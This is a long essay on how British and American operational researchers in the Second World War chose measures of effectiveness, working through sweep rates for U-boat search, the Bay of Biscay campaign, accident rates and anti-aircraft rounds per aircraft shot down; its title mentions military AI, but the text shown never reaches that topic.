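# Choosing measures of effectiveness in Second World War operational research, and what it implies for military AI

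## What operational research was and what a measure of effectiveness does

Operational research, which Americans call operations research, is the scientific study of military operations in progress, carried out for the commanders who run them. It developed in Britain shortly before and during the Second World War, when the armed services began posting civilian scientists to their headquarters to get better results from the aircraft, ships and weapons already in use. The scientists studied questions such as how deep a depth charge should explode and how many merchant ships should sail together. To tell whether one way of working was better than another, they needed a number for how well the operation achieved its purpose, which they called a measure of effectiveness. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, the textbook that came out of the US Navy's wartime work, wrote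 that choosing this number is in many cases "the all-important decision to make in the analysis".

### The analysts and their records

The term "operational research" dates from 1938. It seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, superintendent of the radar research station at Bawdsey in Suffolk, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Rowe applied it to a small team at Bawdsey that was working out how to turn erratic plots from the new coastal radar stations into something fighter controllers could use.

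Patrick Blackett, an experimental physicist who had fought at Jutland as a young naval officer, spread the idea across the services. In September 1940 he formed a group at Anti-Aircraft Command, which ran the guns defending British cities. The group worked on how to aim by radar at bombers the gunners could not see. He staffed it with physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors, though none of them were radio specialists. In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines (U-boats), and in January 1942 to the Admiralty as director of naval operational research. His Coastal Command section had three physicists and eight physiologists and biologists, according to one member's count in a popular history at HistoryNet.

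The American group began with a letter of 16 March 1942, in which Captain W. D. Baker, the anti-submarine warfare officer of the US Atlantic Fleet, asked for a body of civilian analysts. Baker admired the British reports he had been reading, but doubted that the Navy should accept foreign conclusions without being able to check the data. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) includes the letter. Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the group, with the chemist George Kimball as deputy. Within a month Morse had seven scientists, according to CNA, the group's successor; by August 1945 there were about seventy.

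The British and Americans worked differently. Brian McCue observes in his review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War* that the British looked for regularities in the figures and found a theory later, if at all. When naval officers showed Morse's American team a room full of action reports, the team read a few and then went away for a week to build a mathematical theory of search.

Both approaches depended on records that other people had made for other reasons. Blackett listed the contents of an operations room: signals, track charts, combat reports and weather information. Secrecy kept these papers from the laboratories that designed weapons, so anyone who wanted to analyse the records had to work at the headquarters. Baker's list of wanted data puts hours flown on patrol, on escort and in transit before submarines sighted and attacked. By the end of the war, the American group's machine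 room held about 179,000 punched cards on subjects including attacks, sightings and ship losses.

At Bomber Command an intelligence officer questioned each returning crew and recorded on a standard form the target attacked, the time, height, heading and airspeed at bomb release, and what the bomb aimer had in the sight. Analysts then plotted the raid minute by minute, with one cell for each aircraft, on a chart so big that they called it the "Table-cloth". The headquarters cut questions from the form as soon as it could, to spare tired crews. All the record-keeping involved this trade-off, because every figure an analyst wanted took up someone's time at an airfield.

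Morse and Kimball had little faith in the alternative of asking experienced officers what worked. They argued that people remember exciting events and forget the rest, and that the opinions of a few dozen veterans are an unreliable basis for judging what works. Their remedy was to post analysts to forward bases, where they could question crews right after a flight and make sure reports contained usable data. According to CNA, 43 of Morse's analysts had served in the field by the end of the war, across 15 commands.

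### Blackett's note of 1941

Blackett described the job in a short paper, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which the Air Ministry history reprints and which Baker quoted to make the American case. In the typical study he described, the analyst starts with the records of some operation, say six months of air attacks on U-boats, and reduces them to figures. He then tries to explain the results by relating them numerically to the known performance of the weapons and the other facts of the operation. He considers a change of tactics only after that. Blackett thought that merely collecting the figures was "of enormous importance", because operational staffs quite often did not know what they were achieving.

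Blackett based much of his case on the role of chance. In his example, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but operations over some period bring two successes for A and four for B. He asked whether this proves B the better weapon, and pointed to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events. If the average number of hits in a given time is m, the chance of exactly x hits is e^(−m) m^x / x!. His note does not include the calculation for this example. If crews used both weapons equally and A really was 50 per cent more efficient, each success had a 60 per cent chance of being A's, and A would get two or fewer of the six successes about 18 per cent of the time. The department could easily be right, and a commander would have little reason to drop weapon A on this evidence. Counts this small were common in the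 war at sea, where an aircrew might fly for months without sighting a submarine.

Blackett wrote that the scientist often ends up agreeing with common sense, and that the figures then give the staff more confidence in what they are already doing. When two officers disagree about which of two methods is better, the answer may be that one is better by a certain amount in January and worse by a certain amount in June. Numerical thinking of this kind could help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He also warned that a section that merely turned out routine statistics would be "of very limited value".

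Some officers thought the scientists had prejudices of their own. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who commanded the Pathfinder squadrons that marked targets for the main bomber force, complained that the scientists started with preconceived ideas and set out to prove them. A preconception can enter unnoticed through the choice of measure, because the arithmetic that follows may be correct.

### Objectives, proxies and effort

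The objective is the result a commander wants. For an anti-submarine commander, it might be cargo arriving safely. But safe arrivals are hard to credit to any one patrol, and they also depend on the weather, the escorts and where the enemy is. Analysts therefore often counted a proxy, something easier to count that they used in place of the objective, such as submarines sighted. They then compared the count with effort, meaning whatever the operation uses, such as flying hours, rounds of ammunition, money, labour or sorties (a sortie is one operational flight by one aircraft). Sightings per flying hour is one such measure of effectiveness.

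Such a measure can mislead when the proxy differs from the objective. An aircraft that forces a submarine to stay under water, where it is too slow to catch a convoy, has protected cargo even though the crew may have sighted nothing. Morse and Kimball warned of this problem using the example of anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns looked almost worthless when judged by the number of aircraft they shot down, and their value became clear only when an analyst asked whether they kept the ships afloat.

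There is not always a single right measure. In the textbook's everyday example, an analyst could judge a road traffic system by the fall in accidents, the rise in the flow of vehicles, or some ratio of the two, and the data don't determine which to use. Morse and Kimball wanted the analyst to try several measures and look for one that responds clearly to the things under the commander's control and captures the most desirable features of the outcome. The most responsive measure may not be the most important one. Sightings respond quickly to a change in patrol routes, while safe arrivals respond slowly and for many reasons, so an analyst in a hurry will be tempted to use sightings even though safe arrivals matter more. Wartime analysts were in a hurry, and Morse and Kimball argued that a rough early answer was often more useful than a thorough one that came after the decision.

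### Average and marginal yield

Dividing a result by the effort spent so far gives the average yield. A commander with more hours to assign usually needs the marginal yield, the extra result from one more unit of effort. Suppose aircraft are searching a patch of sea, zone A.

| Hours flown in zone A | Total sightings | Average per 100 hours | Extra sightings from the last 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
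| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 300 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

The command flies only 100 hours in zone B and gets 3 sightings, and a second 100 hours there would bring 3 more. With 300 hours in A and 100 in B, the total is 18. The last 100 hours in A produced only 1 sighting, so moving them to B would raise the total to 20. A commander who went by average yield would instead send more aircraft to A, which averages 5 sightings per 100 hours against 3 in B.

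The analyst can easily calculate the average because the records already contain both numbers it requires. To find the marginal figure, the analyst must know what would have happened with slightly more or less effort, which requires either natural variation in past operations or a deliberate trial.

### From a purpose to a decision

Most wartime studies followed roughly the same steps: choose a purpose, count a result, divide it by the effort, allow for the enemy, compare with alternatives, act, and watch for reactions. Air patrols against submarines illustrate how these steps fit together.

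The purpose of the search was to find submarines so that aircraft could attack them. This was part of a larger aim, and improving a part by its own measure can damage the whole, which later analysts called sub-optimization. The obvious result to count was contacts with the enemy. The monthly total depends on how long the aircraft searched, so Morse and Kimball rejected it as a measure of how well they searched and divided it by the hours spent searching. Contacts per hour still rise when more submarines enter the area and fall when the same number spread over a larger sea, even if the quality of the searching stays the same. The next step was to correct for the size of the area and the estimated number of submarines in it. This gives the sweep rate, the area of sea one searching craft effectively covers in an hour or a day.

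A corrected number means little until it is compared with something, such as the figure for another area, another tactic or the best result that theory allows. According to HistoryNet, Blackett made one such comparison on the back of an envelope in April 1941. From the hours that Coastal Command was flying and the time U-boats spent on the surface, he calculated that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were. He looked for a cause and found that the aircraft's black undersides showed up against the pale Atlantic sky, so the command repainted them white. The comparison had shown only that there was a problem, and explaining it took weeks of enquiry and some trials.

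Acting on a finding changes the operation that produced the data. In one American patrol region, analysts showed that crews were flying mostly close to shore, where submarines seldom surfaced, and the command moved some of the flying further out. The submarines offshore soon grew more wary, and contacts per hour there fell, though they stayed about three times as high as inshore. A forecast that assumed the old offshore contact rate would hold would have been too high. Morse and Kimball therefore wanted changes made in small steps where possible, with the measure recalculated after each.

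### What the commander was supposed to add

Analysts left the decisions to commanders. Morse and Kimball defined their work as supplying a quantitative basis for decisions, and by "basis" they meant that the figures were only part of what a commander had to consider. Politics, morale and tradition were "often important but impossible to express in numbers", so analysts deliberately left them out of the measure. Morse and Kimball thought an analyst should mention such matters where he could see them, but that weighing them was the commander's prerogative and responsibility. If the commander then decided against the figures, the analyst was not to take it as a repudiation of his work. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, similarly said that it was the professional officer's business to know how men react to fear, fatigue and discomfort.

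In the case of the inshore patrols, the commander did consider what the measure left out. The aircraft had uses besides making contacts, and other considerations favoured flying near the coast, so he shifted only part of the effort.

Practice did not always follow the doctrine. Morse and Kimball thought a report should contain conclusions but usually no recommendations. H. Larnder, in a memorandum of June 1943 for Coastal Command's analysts, wanted positive recommendations wherever they applied, and gave his staff the court jester's privilege of saying what nobody else could. This privilege applied only within the command. If a study showed that the command had been using some piece of equipment badly, Larnder required a version for outsiders, rewritten so that they could not tell.

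The Air Ministry history concludes that senior scientists "rarely, if ever" went beyond advice. Their advice could still be wide-ranging because, as McCue notes, the analysts usually found the best questions themselves. Slessor resented such advice when Blackett and his colleague E. J. Williams recommended how to use bombers over the Bay of Biscay, and he objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue replies that Williams and Blackett had already forecast correctly about depth charges and convoys, and that their forecasts for the Bay also proved mostly right.

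The choice of measure involves both sides of this division of labour. It looks technical, and analysts were best placed to judge which measures the records could support. But it also determines what counts as success, which is the commander's responsibility. Morse and Kimball therefore required the commander to take part. When different measures favoured different operations, the report had to set out the alternatives so that he could choose. This arrangement requires a commander who has time to examine how the number was produced and knows what it omits.

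## Sightings per flying hour and the sweep rate

Searching for submarines was well suited to measurement because crews repeated the same simple action thousands of times in similar conditions, and squadrons already recorded how long each aircraft flew and what its crew saw. British and American analysts used these records to calculate the sweep rate, correcting the number of sightings for flying time, the area of sea and the number of submarines in it.

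### From contacts to a sweep rate

Let C be the number of contacts in a month and T the total hours of searching. Within one area, C/T gives good warning of changes in enemy operations. Morse and Kimball took any sudden change in it as a sign that the enemy had changed how it hid its submarines or how many it sent.

To compare two areas, the analyst also needs A, the area searched, and N, the average number of enemy craft in it, which has to come from intelligence. The operational sweep rate combines all four:

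Q = C × A / (T × N)

The counts of sightings and U-boats cancel, so the sweep rate, Q, is in square miles per hour. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) tabulates the monthly figures for the bay off western France that most Atlantic U-boats had to cross. In May 1943 aircraft made 98 sightings there in 5,350 hours. The searchable area was 130,000 square miles, and the Allies estimated that it held 8 U-boats on average. Q is therefore 98 × 130,000 / (5,350 × 8), or about 300 square miles an hour. An aircraft flying at 150 knots was finding as many U-boats as it would have if it had seen every one in a strip two miles wide and none outside it.

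Coastal Command's analysts had their own version, which E. J. Williams set out in two reports in 1942. According to the Air Ministry history, sightings equal the area swept multiplied by the density of surfaced U-boats, and the area swept is hours flown × aircraft speed × S, a width that represents search performance. Morse and Kimball's N, by contrast, counts every U-boat in the area, so a boat that spends all day under water lowers their Q but leaves S unchanged. Q therefore reflects both the search and the U-boats' evasion, while S is closer to a measure of how well crews spot the boats that are on the surface.

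The British formula also uses distance, but some officers preferred to specify new aircraft by the hours they could stay up. McCue quotes an account by C. H. Waddington, who later headed the section, in which these officers argued that U-boats surfaced at random, so an airship hovering over one spot should do as well as an aircraft flying about. Waddington answered that this was true only for someone who wanted to watch a U-boat break the surface. A moving aircraft also finds U-boats that are already on the surface.

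### The theoretical rate and hemibel thinking

An analyst can compare Q with what a perfect search would achieve. An aircraft that sees every target within range R on either side searches a strip 2R wide, so at speed v it covers 2Rv square miles an hour. Morse and Kimball took 10 miles as the average range at which a crew could see a surfaced U-boat and 150 knots as the speed of a patrol aircraft, which gives 3,000 square miles an hour.

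Morse and Kimball thought that a first look at any operation needed such comparisons only to the nearest hemibel. A hemibel is half a bel on a logarithmic scale. Since a bel is a factor of ten, a hemibel is a factor of the square root of ten, or a little over three. On this scale 3 is about one hemibel, 10 is two and 10,000 is eight. An operation usually fell short because of one bad component, such as untrained crews or misused equipment, and fixing it improved results by a factor of three or ten. If an operation was already within a factor of three of the theoretical best, they thought changes of detail were very unlikely to improve it much. The coarse scale also suited the data, since they expected to know N only to within a factor of three.

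Their comparison of submarines hunting merchant ships shows how the rule could save work. A submarine that covered 200 miles a day and could see a ship at 15 to 20 miles should have swept 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. In two of the patrol regions the operational rate came close to this, so there was no reason to look for faults in the lookouts or their equipment. In another region the rate was more than a hemibel below the best. The analysts traced the difference to stronger enemy patrols, which kept the submarines under water longer.

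For aircraft hunting U-boats the gap was much wider. In two neighbouring regions the operational rate was about a tenth of 3,000, or two hemibels short. Morse and Kimball attributed at least one of the two hemibels to submerged U-boats. In one of the regions the rate had jumped for a month, and they later learned that the U-boats had spent that month closer to shore and longer on the surface in an all-out attack on shipping. They blamed part of the rest on bored lookouts. A crew might fly for six months without a sighting, and performance at such a task could fall below a third of its best without regular competitive practice.

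Some of the gap may have arisen because Morse and Kimball's standard of 3,000 square miles an hour was too high. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946, chapter *Offensive Search*), a companion report by the US Navy's analysts, gives 1,250 square miles an hour as a typical rate for visual search in good visibility. A rate of 300 is about a quarter of that.

The hemibel is a rule for deciding where to look first, and many worthwhile changes were too small to show up in a comparison rounded to the nearest factor of three. Walton, in a history of Coastal Command's analysts, reports that painting the aircraft white raised detections of U-boats still on the surface by 20 per cent. In March 1943 the command accepted a wider spacing between depth charges because its analysts calculated that the change would raise kills by about 35 per cent.

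### Breaking up "U-boats sunk per flying hour"

The sweep rate covers only the finding of U-boats. A commander who wanted them sunk might have preferred to count U-boats sunk per flying hour, which is closer to the purpose. When that number is low, however, it gives little idea of what to fix. It becomes more useful as a product:

kills per hour = (sightings / hours) × (attacks / sightings) × (kills / attacks)

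McCue's monthly table has no column for attacks, but it allows the first factor to be separated from the other two combined.

| Bay of Biscay | June–September 1942 | May–July 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings per 1,000 hours | 8.9 | 12.0 | × 1.3 |
| U-boats sunk per 100 sightings | 2.5 | 10.0 | × 4.1 |
| U-boats sunk per 1,000 hours | 0.22 | 1.20 | × 5.5 |

Most of the improvement came after the sighting. The fourfold change is rough, because the 1942 column contains only three sinkings, but it is consistent with the changes the command was making to its weapons. McCue also found little correlation between the sweep rate and the chance that a sighting ended in a kill, which is expected if the two had separate causes.

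Few sightings per hour may mean that few U-boats are in the area, that they are submerged, or that crews are searching badly. Some of the bad searching came from how radar operators were selected. According to Walton, the analysts found that operators in the bottom 15 per cent of their training classes never went on to detect a U-boat, and the command began testing operators to remove the weak ones.

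Few attacks per sighting usually means that the U-boat saw the aircraft first and dived. Coastal Command's analysts went through all sightings up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the aircrew spotted them, and another 20 per cent were showing only a periscope. They concluded that keener lookouts would produce more sightings but hardly any more attacks, unless the aircraft also became harder to see.

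A change that improves one factor can worsen the next. In the Bay in May 1943, crews flying above 2,000 feet in very clear weather made 37 sightings per 100 sorties, against 22 for crews flying lower. But a high aircraft has to lose height before it can attack, which gives the U-boat time to dive. *Offensive Search* checked whether this spoiled attacks and found little sign that it did. In Coastal Command's figures for June to November 1943, the share of sightings that led to an attack graded "Class A" was 46 per cent below 2,000 feet and 41 per cent above 4,000.

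A low rate of kills per attack suggests a fault in the weapon or the aim. Up to August 1941, only about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat. Crews were dropping charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, with a lethal radius of perhaps 20 feet. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so it was too shallow for these charges to sink it. More flying or better radar would only have produced more failed attacks. The command later changed the depth setting, the explosive and the aiming, and in 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal.

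### The inshore patrols

In the region where patrols kept too close to shore, the sweep rate was a hemibel below that of its two neighbours month after month, although crews flew many hours there. Morse and Kimball's group first looked for other explanations. It found no sign in attack reports that the submarines were warier than elsewhere. Several squadrons were new, but the experienced ones also did badly. The group then plotted where the aircraft had flown. Crews spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the coast and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, where an hour of flying produced ten times as many contacts.

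The planning staff had not had time to compile flying hours by zone. They had the contact reports, and most contacts came from close to shore because nearly all the flying was there. Morse and Kimball thought these reports might well have led an operations officer to send even more aircraft inshore.

The analysts used contacts per 1,000 hours for this comparison because nobody knew how the seven submarines in the region were spread among the zones. This simpler measure was also the right one for the decision. If the figure was low inshore, an aircraft would find more submarines elsewhere, whether the submarines were avoiding inshore waters or staying submerged there.

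From these yields, Morse and Kimball estimated that moving 2,000 hours a month from the inner zone to the outer would multiply the flying there by 13 and roughly double the region's contacts. The estimate assumed that the submarines would not react. They did, and the offshore yield soon fell to 4 or 5 contacts per 1,000 hours, about three times the inshore yield.

These ratios allow a rough reconstruction. The inshore yield must have been about 1.5 contacts per 1,000 hours, and the original offshore yield about 15. For an extra 2,000 hours to be a thirteenfold increase, crews must have been flying about 170 hours a month offshore. The attractive figure of 15 was therefore based on two or three contacts, so few that chance could have changed it greatly.

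Suppose the command had moved all 2,000 hours offshore and the yield there had fallen to 4.5 contacts per 1,000 hours. The 2,170 hours flown offshore would have produced about 10 contacts, some 7 more than before. The marginal yield of the transferred hours would have been about 3.6 per 1,000, a quarter of the average used in the forecast. The move would still have been worth making, since the same hours produced only 1.5 contacts per 1,000 inshore. But it would have raised the region's monthly total by about 4 contacts, compared with a forecast gain of about 27.

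A second set of data, from patrols off Morocco, supports the general pattern. *Offensive Search* calculated how many contacts crews should have made in each zone from the hours flown, the density of U-boats and a search strip five miles wide. Within 200 miles of land, crews made 5 of an expected 83 contacts, or 6 per cent. Between 400 and 600 miles out, they made 10 of an expected 30. The calculation allows for the number of U-boats in each zone, so the shortfall inshore probably arose because U-boats stayed under water near the air bases.

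Morse and Kimball suspected that submarines seldom came close inshore because so many aircraft were flying there. If so, the poor yield of inshore flying was partly a result of the patrols' success, and a commander who cut them to raise contacts per hour might have led the submarines to return. Other considerations also favoured the coast, and Morse and Kimball did not conclude that the inshore flying was wasted.

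Sternhell and Thorndike tried to estimate this benefit, which sightings per hour don't measure, in another chapter, *Safety of Independent Shipping*. A U-boat also searches for ships, so it has its own sweep rate. They put this at about 150 square miles an hour on the surface and 70 submerged, where the boat is slow and sees only through a periscope. Keeping U-boats down therefore roughly halved the number of ships they found. Pushing them away from the shipping lanes had a similar effect. After the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942, patrols drove the U-boats out of the crowded waters near the coast, and the calculated number of ships they would meet fell from about 60 a month to 30.

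An analyst could not assume such a benefit, however. In the Caribbean in late 1942, flying from Trinidad rose to about 5,000 hours a month, and the U-boats later sank fewer ships. But *Safety of Independent Shipping* calculated that forcing every U-boat in the area to dive twice a day would have taken about 29,000 hours, and sinkings stayed fairly high for several months after the flying increased. The chapter concluded that the U-boats had probably become cautious and begun to leave, and that aircraft had not directly held them down.

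### The Bay of Biscay, 1942 and 1943

Morse and Kimball also used the sweep rate to follow a campaign from month to month. The table below groups McCue's monthly figures into periods according to the main changes in equipment and tactics. It gives two sweep rates for each period, one based on the Allies' wartime estimate of the number of U-boats in the Bay and one based on German records that became available after the war.

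| Period | Main change | Hours | Sightings | Sweep rate, Allied N | Sweep rate, German N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–May 1942 | Mostly daylight patrols | 2,700 | 33 | 250 | 330 |
| Jun–Sep 1942 | Radar and searchlights at night | 13,650 | 122 | 240 | 230 |
| Oct 1942–Jan 1943 | U-boats carry radar receivers | 15,230 | 61 | 70 | 60 |
| Feb–Apr 1943 | 10-centimetre radar arrives | 13,200 | 126 | 180 | 120 |
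| May–Jul 1943 | U-boats surface by day and fight back | 19,950 | 239 | 280 | 160 |
| Aug–Dec 1943 | U-boats stay submerged as long as they can | 34,000 | 62 | 80 | 30 |

At the beginning of 1942 the U-boats mostly surfaced at night, when aircraft could not attack them. Around June a few bombers, about ten according to *Offensive Search*, began night patrols with radar of about 1.5 metres wavelength and the Leigh Light, a searchlight for the last mile of the approach. Daylight patrols also began to find more U-boats, because the night patrols frightened crews into surfacing by day.

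The Germans responded with a receiver, Metox, that picked up the radar's signals before the radar could detect the U-boat. By the autumn the sweep rate had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level. Total sightings would have been a less reliable warning. They fell from 26 in June 1942 to 20 in July, then rose to 37 in August, while the receivers were only starting to arrive. The sweep rate stayed low for four months, even as the amount of flying and U-boat traffic changed. Walton writes that by the autumn Coastal Command's analysts, with help from intelligence, had worked out that the U-boats must be carrying a receiver.

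In early 1943 the British began fitting radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect, and the sweep rate climbed again. It collapsed in August, when crews made 7 sightings in 7,000 hours, compared with 81 in 8,700 hours in July. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had sharply reduced sailings and ordered boats to cross under water as far as possible. An improved German receiver that could detect the new radar did not enter service until October, so it cannot have caused the August fall. McCue judges that staying submerged was the most effective German measure of the campaign, and it needed no new equipment.

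The British could thus see early from a chart of the sweep rate that something had changed, but they needed other evidence to find out what. The seasons made the chart harder to interpret. The rate peaked in the summer of both years, and *Offensive Search* allowed that winter weather might explain part of the fall in late 1942. McCue removed the annual cycle statistically and found that large swings remained, generally upwards when the British introduced equipment and downwards when the Germans did. He points out that this correction probably goes too far. British equipment tended to arrive in spring and German countermeasures in autumn, so removing the annual cycle also removes some of their effect.

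Patrols could also be succeeding when the sweep rate was low, because a U-boat that travelled slowly across the Bay under water spent fewer days attacking convoys.

### How far an uncertain N weakens the measure

N was the only one of the four quantities in the formula that the British could not observe directly. They inferred it from radio direction-finding and other intelligence about U-boat traffic. According to the Air Ministry history, the density in the Bay was known at times to within 20 per cent, better than anywhere else. It was known at least that well from July to September 1942, when the wartime estimates of the number of boats present were within 4 per cent of the German records.

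This accuracy was partly luck, because two Allied errors cancelled out. In those months the Allies counted too many crossings, for example 65 in July when German records show 47. They also underestimated how long each crossing took, at a little over 40 hours by their figures against about 60 in the German records.

In the last five months of 1943, the German records show between two and a half and nearly four times as many U-boats in the Bay as the Allies had estimated. McCue traces the underestimate mainly to the speed of the crossing. By then the boats took roughly 95 to 135 hours to cross because they spent so much of the passage submerged.

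The error in N distorted the trend because it grew when the enemy changed tactics. Staying under water made the U-boats harder to see, which lowered C, and kept them in the Bay longer, which raised the true N. The Allied estimate missed most of the increase in N and so understated how badly the search was going. Morse and Kimball wrote that in the autumn of 1943 the rate fell to the same low values as a year before, but with the German counts it was about half as high. They also thought that the rate had fully recovered by midsummer 1943, whereas with the German counts it was about 70 per cent of the previous summer's rate from May to July.

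From the summer of 1942 onwards, both columns of the table rise and fall together. An analyst thinking in hemibels, and so looking only for large changes, would therefore have recognised that the receivers had made the search less effective, that the new radar had improved it and that submergence had made it worse again. But the estimates for August and November 1943 were wrong by more than the factor of three that Morse and Kimball had allowed, so the sweep rate was too uncertain to rank one bad season against another.

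Secret intelligence created a different problem. In January 1942 crews made 5 sightings in 350 hours. Using the German count of U-boats, this gives a sweep rate of about 470, nearly three times the February figure, though the equipment was the same. McCue's explanation is that in January the British could still read messages enciphered on the U-boats' Enigma machines and used them to direct the aircraft. In February the Germans improved the machine and the British could no longer read the messages. The Allied estimate for January was 9 U-boats, but German records show an average of about 4. McCue suggests that officials inflated the estimate so that the analysts would not notice how unusually successful the crews had been. This is conjecture and it depends on five sightings, but analysts who did not know about the codebreaking could easily have credited its results to lookouts or radar.

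Counting transits instead of boats present reduced the dependence on N. *Offensive Search* divided sightings by the estimated number of U-boat transits, which does not require a guess at how long each transit took. The result was 43 per cent for June to September 1942, 13 per cent for the following four months and 60 per cent for February to July 1943. The Allied count of transits over the whole period was about 12 per cent too high, while the estimate of boats present was about 24 per cent too low. The sighting percentage reached 105 in June 1943 because crews could sight the same boat more than once. It also rises with extra flying, so it measures what the whole force achieved rather than how well it used each hour.

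### Accidents per flying hour

Flying hours can also be the wrong thing to divide by. Transport Command, which moved passengers, freight and new aircraft, lost few aircraft in combat, so accidents mattered more to it than to other commands. The Air Ministry required reports of accidents per hour flown. The command's analysts objected that many accidents happen during take-off or landing, which each occur once per flight, however long the flight lasts.

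The Air Ministry history illustrates this with invented figures of one take-off or landing accident per 100 flights and one accident en route per 1,000 hours.

| | 5-hour sorties | 10-hour sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in 1,000 hours | 200 | 100 |
| Take-off and landing accidents | 2 | 1 |
| Accidents en route | 1 | 1 |
| Accidents per 1,000 hours | 3 | 2 |
| Accidents per 100 flights | 1.5 | 2 |

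The official rate falls by a third when sorties become longer, although neither risk has changed. Dividing by the number of flights would instead make the longer sorties look more dangerous. The analysts wanted separate rates, with take-off and landing accidents divided by the number of take-offs, accidents en route by hours in the air, and damage to parked aircraft by time on the ground. According to the history, part of the general fall in accident rates during the war probably came from longer flights.

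## Rounds per aircraft shot down and the reliability of kill counts

Anti-aircraft gunners judged their shooting by the number of shells they fired for each aircraft they brought down. Batteries could count the shells from their ammunition stocks, but the aircraft were harder to count because at night gunners often could not see the bomber they were firing at, let alone tell whether it crashed twenty miles away. The measure therefore depended on who decided that an aircraft had been destroyed and what evidence they used.

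### What planners expected and what the guns achieved

When British planners worked out how much ammunition to make, they assumed that heavy guns, which fired at high-flying bombers, would need 500 rounds to destroy an aircraft, and that light guns, which dealt with low attacks, would need 200. They wanted 350,000 heavy rounds a month, enough to destroy 700 aircraft. Results from the First World War made the figure of 500 look reasonable. According to a wartime press item, *Anti-Aircraft Fire*, American batteries in France shot down 17 aircraft in the last months of 1918, using an average of 605 rounds per aircraft.

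In September 1940, when the Germans began their sustained night raids on London, British batteries fired about 260,000 heavy rounds, according to *Anti-Aircraft Weapons* on the history website Spartacus Educational. At the planners' rate, they would have shot down 520 aircraft. The site gives an estimate of one aircraft per 30,000 shells, or about nine aircraft.

An appendix to the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941) gives a second set of figures that looks very different. The division defended south-east England outside London, but the appendix also covers Anti-Aircraft Command as a whole.

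| Month | All guns, rounds per aircraft claimed | Heavy guns, estimated rounds per aircraft brought down |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 | 344 | – |
| August 1940 | 232 | – |
| September 1940 | 1,798 | 30,000 |
| October 1940 | – | 11,000 |
| January 1941 | – | 4,000 |

The two September figures differ by a factor of 17, probably mainly because of darkness. Between July and October the 6th Division claimed 203 aircraft by day and only 18 at night. A September figure for all guns therefore divides shells fired largely at night by aircraft claimed largely in daylight, so it does not measure how the guns performed in either condition. The 30,000 makes sense as a figure for night fire alone. A popular account, *operations research* (2019), gives more than 20,000 rounds per aircraft for the opening of the Battle of Britain and 4,000 for the following year. The 20,000 must also refer to night fire,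 during the autumn raids, because the guns as a whole were using 344 rounds per claim when the battle started in July.

The division's own record for the first fourteen months of the war shows that its heavy guns fired 298 rounds per aircraft claimed when the crews could see their targets, and 2,444 when they could not or when they fired a barrage, a curtain of shells across the bombers' expected path. Its Bofors light guns fired 200 per claim. If the claims were roughly right, the planners' assumptions were sound for visible aircraft but failed because the Germans attacked at night.

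A change in the mix of seen and unseen targets could therefore change the overall figure greatly. At the division's two rates for heavy guns, firing 15 per cent of the ammunition at unseen targets gives 344 rounds per aircraft shot down, and firing 95 per cent gives 1,798. The figure could have risen fivefold between July and September even if every crew shot as well as before. A commander who forbade all firing at unseen aircraft would have lowered the figure but shot down fewer bombers.

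### Why the number fell

To hit an aircraft, a battery needed its bearing, range and height. The crew fed these into a predictor, a machine that calculated where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. In the summer of 1940, gun-laying radar supplied range and bearing but not height. An attachment for measuring elevation arrived only late in the German offensive. The 6th Division had 21 radar sets at the beginning of the Battle of Britain and 35 by October.

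Air Marshal Sholto Douglas, who took over Fighter Command in November 1940 and had operational control of the guns, linked the improvement to radar. In his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1948), he wrote that as equipment arrived early in 1941, the heavy guns soon needed fewer rounds per aircraft at night than the 1918 standard for daylight. He must have meant a much worse standard than the Americans' 605 rounds, because 4,000 rounds per aircraft is far more than that.

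General Sir Frederick Pile, who led Anti-Aircraft Command, gave scientists much of the credit for its technical progress. In his despatch in The London Gazette (1947), he described how young scientists and specialist officers trained on the radar sets at a school in Petersham and then lived on the gun sites to help the crews use them.

Other things changed in the same months. Pile wrote that 70,000 recruits had their first anti-aircraft training on gun sites during the first three months of the battle, mostly where the guns were in constant action, so shooting would probably have improved with practice alone. The number of heavy guns rose from 1,200 in July 1940 to 1,691 in May 1941, according to Douglas's despatch in The London Gazette (1948). Douglas and Pile also regrouped the searchlights in threes to give a stronger light, though Douglas later concluded that this had not made up for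 the wider gaps between groups.

Gunners were also firing fewer barrages. In January 1941 an unnamed Army authority told the press that crews were now aiming all their shells to hit (*Better Shooting*, Evening Post, 1941). Barrages and other fire at unseen targets had used eight times as many rounds per claim as fire at visible ones, so firing fewer barrages could have lowered the average number of rounds per claim even if aim had not improved.

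Radar is still the most likely main cause of a fall this large, from 30,000 rounds to 4,000, because it gave crews information they had previously had to guess. But the size of the fall does not measure how much radar contributed. To measure that, an analyst would have needed to compare batteries with and without the new equipment on the same nights, against the same raids.

### Claims that nobody could check

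An official British compilation credited ground guns with 444 aircraft in 1940, more than a seventh of all those shot down over Britain. The historian who published the 6th Division's report later compared British claims of all kinds with the Luftwaffe's administrative records, which the Germans kept for their own use and had no reason to falsify. He found that the claims were often accurate or even too low in quiet periods, but nearly always too high in busy ones, sometimes grossly. He found the same pattern in other air forces and campaigns.

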